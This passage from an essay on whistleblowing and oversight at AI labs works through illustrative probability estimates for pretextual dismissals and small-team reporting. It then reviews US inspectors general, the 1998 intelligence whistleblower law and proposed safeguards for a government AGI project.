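It is easy to read too much into some of these signs. A company that adds detail has not necessarily changed its reasons, and three people who broke different rules should get different explanations. It would be more suspicious if OpenAI had dropped one accusation when it turned out to be false and found another, but the company has given too little detail for outsiders to check whether that happened.

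A sign is useful only if it is more common in dishonest dismissals than in honest ones. Suppose 90% of employers who dismiss someone on a pretext give no written reasons, but so do 70% of honest employers, because their lawyers advise it. An observer who began at even odds should then put the chance of a pretext at

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%.

Now suppose instead that the employer had let colleagues off for the same breach, and that this is true of 60% of pretextual dismissals and 10% of honest ones. The chance rises to

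0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%.

The percentages are invented, but unequal treatment is probably the most informative of the five signs, and nothing is publicly known about it in either case. An observer also cannot multiply the signs together as if they were independent, because a lawyer's advice to say little would produce both missing reasons and unclear ones.

### When only a few people know

All this becomes harder when a lab restricts a project to a handful of staff. Suppose a project has a fault that each person on it has a 10% chance of noticing. In a team of 50, it is almost certain (99.5%) that somebody will notice. In a team of eight, the chance is

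1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%.

Restricting the team does protect its secrets. If each member has a 0.5% chance of leaking something dangerous, the chance of a leak falls from 22% in the larger team to 4% in the smaller one.

But people who notice a fault may not report it, especially in a small team, where an anonymous critic is easier to identify. Suppose half of those who notice the fault would report it in the larger team, but only a fifth in the smaller one. The chance of at least one report is then 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% for the larger team and 1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15% for the smaller. With these invented figures, the restriction prevents most leaks but also most warnings.

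Loyalty could make the difference larger. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but eight people who work together every day may talk each other out of reporting. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about treaties, where the value of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

A small team therefore needs stronger outside checks than a large one, although its secrets may also be the most dangerous to share. That favours vetted recipients over the other two positions. A cleared auditor could interview everyone on the team at regular intervals, whether or not anyone has complained, so that managers would learn nothing from knowing that a particular employee had talked to the auditor. Baker and colleagues also list interviews among their checks, but note that people may be able to lie undetected.

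### Inspectors general and cleared staff

Governments have long had employees who know secrets too dangerous to publish. In the United States, many federal agencies have an inspector general, who investigates waste, abuse and lawbreaking there and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. For staff with security clearances, the inspector general comes closest to a vetted person who is always available to receive reports involving secrets.

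Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the agency's head has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee can still go to the committees after giving notice and following instructions on how to protect the secrets involved. This procedure has several features of a good rule, since the recipients can lawfully see the information, there are deadlines, and one official's refusal does not end the matter.

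It has serious limits. The act's definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so an employee's belief that a lawful project is too dangerous might not qualify. An inspector general can recommend changes but usually cannot order them. The law forbids agencies to revoke a security clearance in reprisal, but courts seldom review clearance decisions, and someone who loses a clearance may be unable to work in the field at all.

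Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. In 2019 the intelligence agencies' inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice that it did not meet the legal definition of an "urgent concern". Congress received it the following month, after the dispute had become public. Trump removed Atkinson in April 2020, and in January 2025 he dismissed about 17 other inspectors general at once.

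Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what safeguards would be needed if the US government took over AGI development. Staff would probably need clearances, and public disclosure could be a crime. She proposes a channel that has to resolve a technical employee's concern, not just record it, and a surrogate who argues the case so that the employee can stay anonymous. In a team of eight, the content of the complaint might still reveal who made it.

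For emergencies she looks to CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Any government official could write a message, at least in 1979, but only the National Security Agency could send it on. A similar system at an AI project would be fast, but whoever was responsible for sending messages on could block a warning.

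Hastings-Woodhouse would also relax the "substantial and specific danger" standard in the law for government contractors, so that an employee would only need to reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Many anxious people could meet that standard, which would be a problem if they were talking to newspapers. It would be much less of a problem if they were talking to a cleared official, since a mistaken concern would only take up an afternoon of the official's time.

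Her plan supplements ordinary government oversight with a specialised audit team and a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to block the training of a new model. The power to block training would address the main weakness of the inspector general, who can only write a report after finding that a project is dangerous.

Private labs have nothing quite like this. OpenAI chose its embedded assessors and agreed their tasks with them. An inspector general, by contrast, has a legal right to an agency's records and does not need a new contract to look at a different system. An equivalent for AI labs would need that right, staff who could understand a missing safety test, and protection from dismissal by the company or officials it was investigating. It would also need some power to act on what it found, or a frightened engineer might get the same answer MacLean got when he called.
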